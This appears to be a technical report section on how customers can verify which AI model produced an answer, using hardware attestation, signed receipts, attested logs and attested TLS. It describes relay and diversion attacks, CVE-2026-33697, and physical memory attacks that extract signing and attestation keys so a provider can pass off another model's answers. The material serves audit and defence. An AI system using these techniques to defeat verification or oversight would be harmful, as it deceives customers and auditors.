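*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found no company selling a hardware-backed certificate for each output. It traces the idea to Laminator, an academic system. The closest commercial features it found were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to their models' intermediate reasoning, but these don't cover the whole process from request to answer.

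### One answer, checked from beginning to end

Suppose Model A has public weights and is small enough to run in a Nitro Enclave. Its weights hash to a3f0 and Model B's to b91c (invented values, much shorter than real hashes). An auditor has inspected the serving program, confirmed that it loads the same bytes it hashes, and published the program's measurements.

The customer starts a session by sending the nonce 5d21. The program has already hashed the weights and generated a signing key. It requests an attestation document $D$ that contains the nonce, the public key and the weights hash. (AIR puts the weights hash in the receipt instead.) The customer then sends a question $q$ and receives an answer $a$ with the signature

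$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(H(D),\, H(q),\, H(a))$$

The customer makes eight checks:

1. **Root certificate.** The document's certificates must lead to the customer's own copy of AWS's root certificate. A provider that makes its own document for Model B would have to forge an AWS certificate or steal an AWS key.
2. **Report signature.** The signature on $D$ must match the public key in its certificate. A provider with a genuine document that contains b91c could change it to a3f0, but it would then need a new signature from AWS's hypervisor.
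3. **Nonce.** The document must contain 5d21. A document saved last month, when Model A did run, would pass only if the provider had predicted the customer's random number.
4. **Measurements.** PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 must equal the auditor's values, and none may be all zeros. To use a program that loads Model B and reports a3f0, the provider would need one with the same hashes as the approved program, or an auditor who approved the dishonest one.
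5. **Weights hash.** The document must contain a3f0. If the provider gives the approved program Model B's files, the program reports b91c. Passing would take a working set of Model B's weights that hashes to a3f0.
6. **Key binding.** The key that verifies $s$ must be the one in $D$. A provider that wants to sign with its own key would have to get that key into the document, but the approved program includes only the key it generated.
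7. **Answer signature.** The signature $s$ must be valid for the three hashes. Without the enclave's private key, the provider would have to forge it, so its best hope is to extract the key from the enclave.
8. **Answer hash.** The customer hashes the question they sent and the text they received, and both results must match the signed ones. If the provider replaced Model A's answer with Model B's on the way out, the two texts would need the same hash. If it shortened the question on the way in, the question's hash would differ.

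A customer who skips check 6 loses most of the protection. The provider can run Model A in an enclave, send the customer that enclave's genuine attestation document, and sign Model B's answers with its own key. Checks 1 to 5 pass because the document is real, and checks 7 and 8 pass because the provider signed the text it sent. Tsyrulnikov describes a related attack in which someone steals a signing key and pairs it with another machine's report.

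The customer needs to run the first six checks only once per session, but then the nonce shows only that the session is new. If the customer asks the same question twice, the provider could return the first answer and signature again. Adding a new random number to each question prevents this, because the number changes $H(q)$.

For a large model, the customer also needs evidence about the GPU. The provider gains nothing on this answer by relaying the question to someone else's genuine Model A machine, because Model A would still produce the answer. But the provider could choose to relay questions only for customers who check.

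### Answers without receipts

A receipt is evidence only about the answer it covers. A provider could give Model A to customers who ask for receipts and Model B to everyone else, then show a regulator a million valid receipts. AIR's sequence numbers don't solve this, because the count restarts whenever the program does and an answer from a machine outside the system never gets a number, though a gap does suggest a missing receipt. An outside log independently records when and in what order it receives receipts, but as Tsyrulnikov notes, it can't detect one that the provider never submitted.

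In a stronger arrangement, the measured program withholds each answer until an entry for it is in a log, and attested code also keeps the log. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built such a log for a different purpose in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. Their system, CORDE, runs AI agents that handle private data inside a TEE. An agent sometimes must send some of that data out, for example in a web search, and the provider might want to hide this from the user. CORDE therefore records exactly what data is leaving, where it is going and why before releasing it.

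CORDE logs disclosures of user data, not answers, but a provider could handle receipts the same way:

1. The serving program sends the receipt to a ledger program, which runs in a separate TEE.
2. The ledger gives the receipt the next number in that customer's series and stores it.
3. The ledger confirms that the receipt is permanently in the log, and only then does the serving program release the answer.

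To read the log, the customer sends a new nonce. The ledger signs the nonce together with the customer's identity and the number of their latest receipt, say 17. The customer must then receive receipts 1 to 17, each with a valid signature. If the provider deletes receipt 9, the customer sees the gap. If the provider restores an old copy of the log that ends at 12, the ledger program detects the mismatch because it keeps the latest state in protected memory.

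The provider could also run two ledgers, recording Model B's answers in one and showing customers the other. Both ledgers could run the approved program and pass attestation. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by having each ledger generate its own key when it starts. The serving program works with only one ledger key and shows customers which one, so they can check that the ledger they read later has the same key.

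In tests on 723 agent tasks, each log entry took 43 milliseconds on average, and logging made the tasks take 0.44% longer. All 13,402 requests the outside servers received matched a log entry. A ledger on three machines could handle about 880 entries a second. That is too few for a service that gives a thousand answers a second, but Shiina and colleagues suggest giving separate groups of customers their own ledgers, since each customer needs a complete record only of their own data.

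The provider can still switch the log off. Shiina and colleagues assume the provider will avoid doing anything customers could detect, but they acknowledge customers may be unable to tell deliberate obstruction from a crash. If too many of the ledger's machines fail at once, its key is lost and a new ledger can't authenticate the old records. Outside witnesses would still help if someone broke into the TEE and rewrote the log.

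A customer who reads only their own series can't tell what other customers received. CORDE keeps a second numbered series for records addressed to the provider. A similar series for an auditor could cover every customer's receipts, and the auditor could compare the total with the provider's bills. If the provider charged for a million answers from Model A in June and the log contains receipts for only 900,000, the auditor can ask which machines produced the other 100,000.

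## When does a valid attestation still mislead?

A customer can check a genuine hardware signature correctly and still be wrong about which model answered. The report may come from a machine other than the one that received the question, or someone may have extracted a signing key from the hardware and used it to sign false reports or answers. The provider could arrange either more easily than a stranger could, because it runs the network around the attested machine and may own the machine.

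### How attested TLS joins a report to a connection

A TLS certificate identifies a domain, and an attestation report describes a machine. Attested TLS is a family of protocols meant to ensure that the customer's connection ends in the machine the report describes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RA-TLS, an early design from 2018, in which software in the protected environment generates its own TLS key and ties it to the hardware's report. The software typically uses the key with a self-signed certificate.

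Cocos AI, a system for computing on several parties' confidential data, used a similar method. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how a connection worked:

1. The customer's program picks a 64-byte nonce $n$ and sends it in the first message of the TLS handshake.
2. Software inside the protected environment makes a new key pair for this connection and computes $H(\text{public key}, n)$.
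3. The hardware signs a report that contains this hash.
4. The software puts the report in its TLS certificate and sends it.
5. The customer's program recomputes the hash, checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with the approved values.

The nonce shows that the report is new. The public key is supposed to show that it belongs to this connection.

### Relay and diversion

If the report contains the customer's nonce but no key, the provider can mislead the customer without forging a signature or stealing a key. The provider accepts the connection on an ordinary server, using its genuine company certificate, and passes the nonce to an attested machine that runs Model A. It shows the customer the valid report from that machine. The customer then sends the question to the ordinary server, where Model B answers it.

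This is a relay attack. Putting the server's public key in the report makes it harder, because the ordinary server then needs the matching private key to complete the handshake, and that key should exist only inside the attested machine.

In a diversion attack, a connection meant for one attested server ends at another machine without the customer noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* attributes this to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location. If the other machine is uncompromised and runs Model A, the customer still gets the model they paid for, but the attacker may have chosen that machine because they have physical access to its hardware.

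Gu and colleagues study attacks in which the customer's question becomes readable at a false endpoint while the genuine service still produces the answer. The answer is correct, so the customer has no reason to suspect anything. One way to carry out the attack requires two things:

$$T \wedge B \Rightarrow \text{successful relay}$$

$T$ is the ability to pass the identity check, for example by holding the private key for the company's certificate. $B$ is a copy of the secret that lets the attested environment receive data under its report, as long as the report still applies to the new connection. An outsider usually has to obtain both, but the provider in the example already has $T$ because it owns the certificate.

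Some designs use one long-lived key in both the certificate and the report. If the provider generated that key and installed it in the attested machine, the provider also has $B$. A verifier therefore needs to know that the program created the key itself and can't export it.

### The formal analysis of 2026

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined protocols that send the attestation report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a peer-reviewed security conference.

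They tested whether a customer and a server that use the same report must also share the same secret. If the customer accepts report $E$ on a connection with secret $s_1$, and the server issued $E$ for a connection with secret $s_2$, the protocol should guarantee that

$$s_1 = s_2.$$

If the report isn't tied to a secret from its own connection, it can end up on someone else's. Sardar and colleagues considered three such secrets, each giving a stronger guarantee than the one before. Level 1 ties the report to the Diffie-Hellman secret, $g^{ab}$ in the earlier example. Level 2 ties it to a key that protects the handshake messages, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the question.

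The table's results come from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), which analysed seven choices of data to put in the attestation report. The paper is an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols.

| Data in the report | Systems or drafts that use it, according to the finders | Highest level reached |
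|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | None named | None |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None named | 1 |
| Server's public key | None named | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None named | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry prototype, Meta's updated design | None |
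| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of an IETF draft | 1 |

None of the seven reaches level 3, because the report can't contain anything derived from the key that encrypts the question. That key depends on every handshake message up to the server's authentication code, and the server sends its certificate, with the report inside, before that code.

Sardar and colleagues propose a different binding that reaches level 2, but they say it may be impossible to reach level 3 during the handshake without further assumptions. Their account of the weaker levels has changed. Miladinovic and colleagues, summarising the findings earlier in 2026, wrote that none of the seven reached even level 1. In August, Sardar and colleagues wrote that three of them did.

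### What an attacker needs first

The analysis led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws that covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key from the protected environment. The entry lists three ways to do this: physical access to the server, side channels, and transient execution attacks, which exploit work a processor does speculatively and then discards. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, with local access required and high attack complexity.

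That precondition makes the flaw much harder to exploit than "all seven bindings are insecure" suggests. Cocos AI made a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract the key before the customer's program timed out. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that the protocol is secure as long as the key stays in the TEE, but they accept the main criticism that the attestation report adds no separate protection if the key leaks.

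Sardar and colleagues point out that a key can leak without an attack on the hardware. The operator may have supplied it from outside, or a bug in the program may reveal it. An attacker may also guess a key generated from poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The researchers don't claim that this broke any particular attested TLS system. But a hardware report wouldn't reveal the problem, because the hardware signs the public key without checking how the software made the private key.

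In Sardar and colleagues' sketch of the relay attack, the attacker needs no stolen key if the nonce is the only link between the report and the connection. This matters for WhatsApp because Meta put the app's TLS random number in the report to fix the freshness problem that Trail of Bits found. That stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one. In slides from April, Sardar (2026) noted that the security review had not used formal methods. Sardar and colleagues say Meta has since updated its design to include the public key, but they still consider it vulnerable.

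### Responses to the findings

By September, Sardar and colleagues had listed 14 published entries about attestation during the handshake, with severities from 6.3 to 10. Three of them describe the original Cocos AI flaw, so there are fewer than 14 separate flaws. According to their timeline, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype on 22 July 2026, and one IETF draft specification was withdrawn the next day. Edgeless Systems published advisories in July and August. In September a smaller company, Privasys, archived two implementations of the method and moved to attestation after the handshake.

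This history and the claim that Contrast and Meta's system remain vulnerable come from a draft written by the people who found the vulnerability. The timeline lists acknowledgements from Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, but none from Meta.

Cocos AI changed its protocol, and its *Beyond the Identity Crisis* claims that version 0.9.0 reaches level 2 by using a value that both sides derive from the TLS session. Sardar and colleagues list two further critical advisories for Cocos AI in August, although these may concern other parts of the system.

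Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. He argues that the flaw is in one way of linking an attestation report to a connection, and that the hardware and its reports still work as intended. Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but his distinction is correct, because the report in the relay described above accurately describes the machine that produced it.

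Responses to the criticism of the IETF drafts have been less direct. In March 2026, Tirumaleswar Reddy, who wrote one of the criticised drafts, and a colleague proposed a separate specification for tying a report to a private key, because checking the two independently can allow relay attacks. Nathan Ritz, who wrote another, has been working on his own formal analysis. In *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*, Rescorla objected to the withdrawn draft's successor on procedural grounds, because it adds a message to TLS and changes how the keys are derived, which the working group's charter forbids. He gave no opinion on its security.

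### Tying the report to the right connection

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when both sides already have the key that will encrypt the question. They believe this can reach level 3. Sardar is also an author of the draft specification for this approach, as he mentions in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list. Miladinovic and colleagues note the drawback that some application data would pass over the connection before the attestation is complete. To deal with this, a customer's program can hold back the question until it has checked the report.

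Another approach is to attest the temporary key instead of the certificate's key. TLSLatch, built by Gu and colleagues, attests that the server's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange, $g^b$, came from the protected environment. A provider with only the certificate's private key could still send its own $g^b$, but would have no valid evidence for that value. If it sent the attested value, it couldn't compute the connection's keys because it wouldn't know $b$.

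TLSLatch also blocks the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. It requires no changes to applications, certificates or TLS software. Gu and colleagues tested it on a server with a processor from Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker. Small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an open-source gateway that puts one encrypted connection inside another. TLSLatch doesn't help if the provider can read the protected memory, because the provider could then take $b$ or read the question directly.

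Van Lare would attest the machine before anyone opens a connection. A machine that passes receives a secret and uses it to authenticate the connection, so a server that never passed can't authenticate. Like using AWS's key service to release a signing key, this works only if the provider can't get the secret some other way.

Tying reports to individual connections can be impractical for a large service. Flashbots, which builds infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, switched to session binding and then found that it suited large, latency-sensitive systems poorly, according to its *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*. Flashbots' *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* warns customers against checking one attested connection and trusting the provider's domain from then on, because one domain can have several certificates. In the example, the provider could hold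 one certificate for the attested machine with Model A and another for an ordinary server with Model B.

### Can Model B's answer carry Model A's signature?

A successful relay gives the provider control of the connection, so the provider can read the question. If the customer checks only the connection, the provider can also return any text it likes, which is enough to commit the fraud in the example.

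The attested program signs only what Model A generated, so a provider that uses Model B has no valid signature for the answer. The provider can instead relay the question to the attested program and receive a signed answer from Model A. Relaying saves the provider no money, but it reveals the question, which the customer may have wanted to keep private.

The result changes if the provider obtains a key:

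| What the provider uses | Can Model B's answer pass if the customer checks only the attested connection? | Can it pass if the customer checks the attested program's signature on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A relayed report with only a nonce to tie it to the connection | Yes | No |
| A stolen TLS key from the attested machine, where the report is tied only to that key | Yes | No, if a different key signs answers |
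| A stolen key for signing answers | No | Yes |
| A stolen attestation key from the hardware | Yes | Yes |

The answer in the second row is a reason to use separate keys for connections and answers. Separate keys protect against a bug that reveals only one of them, but much less against an attacker who can read the protected memory, because both keys are usually there.

Signed answers are therefore much better evidence of which model ran than an attested connection is, though the connection matters more for privacy. A customer who cares about both the model's identity and privacy needs to check the signatures and the connection.

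### Keys taken from the hardware

The last two rows of the table require an attack on the protected environment. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two practical attacks of this kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed in 2025. In both, the attacker must open the server to place a device between its memory modules and their slots.

Processors with TEEs encrypt the protected memory, but current server designs do it deterministically. Leaving out the details, the encrypted value $C$ is

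$$C = E_K(\text{address}, \text{data}).$$

Until the key $K$ changes, the same data at the same address always produces the same $C$. Someone watching the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, even though they can't read it, and TEE.fail uses such patterns to recover secrets. Battering RAM maps several addresses to the same place in memory.

Which keys an attacker can steal depends on the processor. Sakurai assumes that such attacks can expose protected memory as plain text, including a program's key for signing answers. Intel's SGX and TDX also keep the attestation key in main memory, so an attacker could extract it and forge whole reports. Sakurai doesn't extend the assumption to the attestation key of AMD's SEV-SNP. Under his assumption, a provider with an AMD server could still steal the answer-signing key and use it to sign Model B's answers while presenting a genuine report.

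Suppose the provider has extracted the attestation key from an Intel server. The provider writes a report containing the auditor's approved measurements, Model A's hash a3f0, the customer's nonce 5d21 and a public key of its own, then signs it with the extracted key. It uses the private key that matches its public key to sign Model B's answer. All eight of the customer's checks pass, with Intel's root certificate in place of AWS's, even though Model B can run on a machine without protected hardware.

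The forged report could also undermine the evidence about the GPU on machines like Tinfoil's, where customers infer from the processor's report that the GPU passed its check.

A chipmaker can revoke a stolen attestation key once it knows about the theft. An honest company would report a compromised server, but the provider in the example stole the key from its own machine and would benefit from hiding the theft.

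As of 2026, Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic because it would require changing the processor's encryption unit. Intel's older SGX for consumer computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of performance.

### What the chipmakers promise

The chipmakers don't promise security against physical attacks of this kind. TEE.fail has no CVE entry. Intel and AMD published announcements about WireTap, a related attack, but no CVE entry. AMD did rate BadRAM, another attack on confidential computing, 5.3 out of 10 for severity. Sardar and colleagues list CVE entries for three attacks described in 2026 papers, Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked, with scores between 4.0 and 5.9.

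They compare these scores with the 7.5 for attested TLS and conclude that it is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for that. TEE.fail has no score because of what the manufacturers promise, not because of how much damage the attack can do. And the attacker in CVE-2026-33697 needs a stolen key, and attacking the hardware is one way to get it.

Companies that use the technology have often been less clear about the exclusion of physical attacks. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) gives several examples. Anthropic wrote that an enclave for chat sessions "includes protections against physical attacks." Cloudflare presented AMD's memory encryption as a safeguard for data on stolen servers. Microsoft discussed the protections at length in its marketing without mentioning the exclusion.

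The exclusion may be acceptable for a typical cloud customer. A hospital that rents a protected virtual machine mainly wants to keep out other tenants, hackers and prying administrators, and the cloud company restricts physical access to its servers and has little to gain from opening one. Here, though, the provider is the suspect, and if it owns the servers, it can take its time opening them in its own building. It also saves money on every answer it gives with Model B instead of Model A.

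The provider would still need people with the right skills, and the work would leave physical evidence of fraud. That might deter a small reseller, but a large provider could spread the cost over billions of answers, because one stolen attestation key can sign any number of reports.

Even if nobody has tampered with the server, a customer has to trust a chip they can't inspect. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* discusses TEEs for uses such as monitoring an international treaty, where the parties have strong reasons to cheat. It considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem.

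### Proving whose building the machine is in

A customer worried about physical access can ask for proof that the machine is somewhere the provider can't reach. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide that proof, because a report from a server in a guarded data centre has the same form as one from a server in the provider's basement.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds the missing information. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears either in its reports or in the manufacturer's certificate for the key that signs them. The data centre's operator records each server's identifier and signs a certificate for it. The customer checks the hardware report in the usual way, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one the operator certified.

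If the provider makes a report on its own server and attaches a certificate for one of the data centre's servers, the identifiers differ. Comparing them exposes the mismatch even if the provider has extracted its own server's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware, and the prototype also supports AMD and Arm.

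TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation signing the certificates is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. If the provider owns the data centre, it would be certifying itself. A provider could also extract a key from a server before moving the server into someone else's data centre. Sakurai suggests that the organisation reset such secrets when it installs a machine, if the hardware allows it.

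The customer still needs to tie the report to the connection or the answer. Otherwise, a provider with a compliant machine in the certified data centre can relay that machine's report while a different machine answers, and the identifiers will match.

AMD and Intel have related schemes. AMD can give a registered cloud company keys that identify machines as belonging to that company, and Intel lets owners sign statements about their platforms. Sakurai points out that each scheme works only with its own manufacturer's processors. A research design called DCEA uses TPMs for the same purpose, but in its evaluation a quote took about 550 milliseconds from a physical TPM and 300 from a virtual one.

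### TPMs and Nitro

The relay problem also applies to TPMs and Nitro Enclaves, because neither automatically ties its report to a TLS connection. The customer has to make sure the report contains the key that protects the connection or signs the answer.

The memory attacks wouldn't reveal the attestation key of a separate TPM chip, because the chip keeps the key out of the server's main memory. But the owner of an ordinary machine with a TPM doesn't need the key, because they can change the running program after the measurement. TPMs have also had flaws. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM attestation that required no physical access.

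Nitro Enclaves differ mainly in physical access, because a provider that rents from AWS can't put a device in the server's memory slots. Sakurai's account of TEE.fail and Battering RAM concerns Intel's and AMD's TEEs, so it doesn't settle whether a similar device would expose an enclave's memory on an AWS server. The customer therefore still relies on AWS to guard the building. An AWS instance that uses AMD's SEV-SNP depends on AMD's memory encryption, but the provider can't physically reach that server either.

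A Nitro document also gives the customer some of the information that TEE Anchor adds to other reports. Only AWS can issue a genuine one, so the customer at least knows that it came from AWS hardware. An Intel or AMD report identifies the company that made the processor, but the provider may have bought the processor and now own it.
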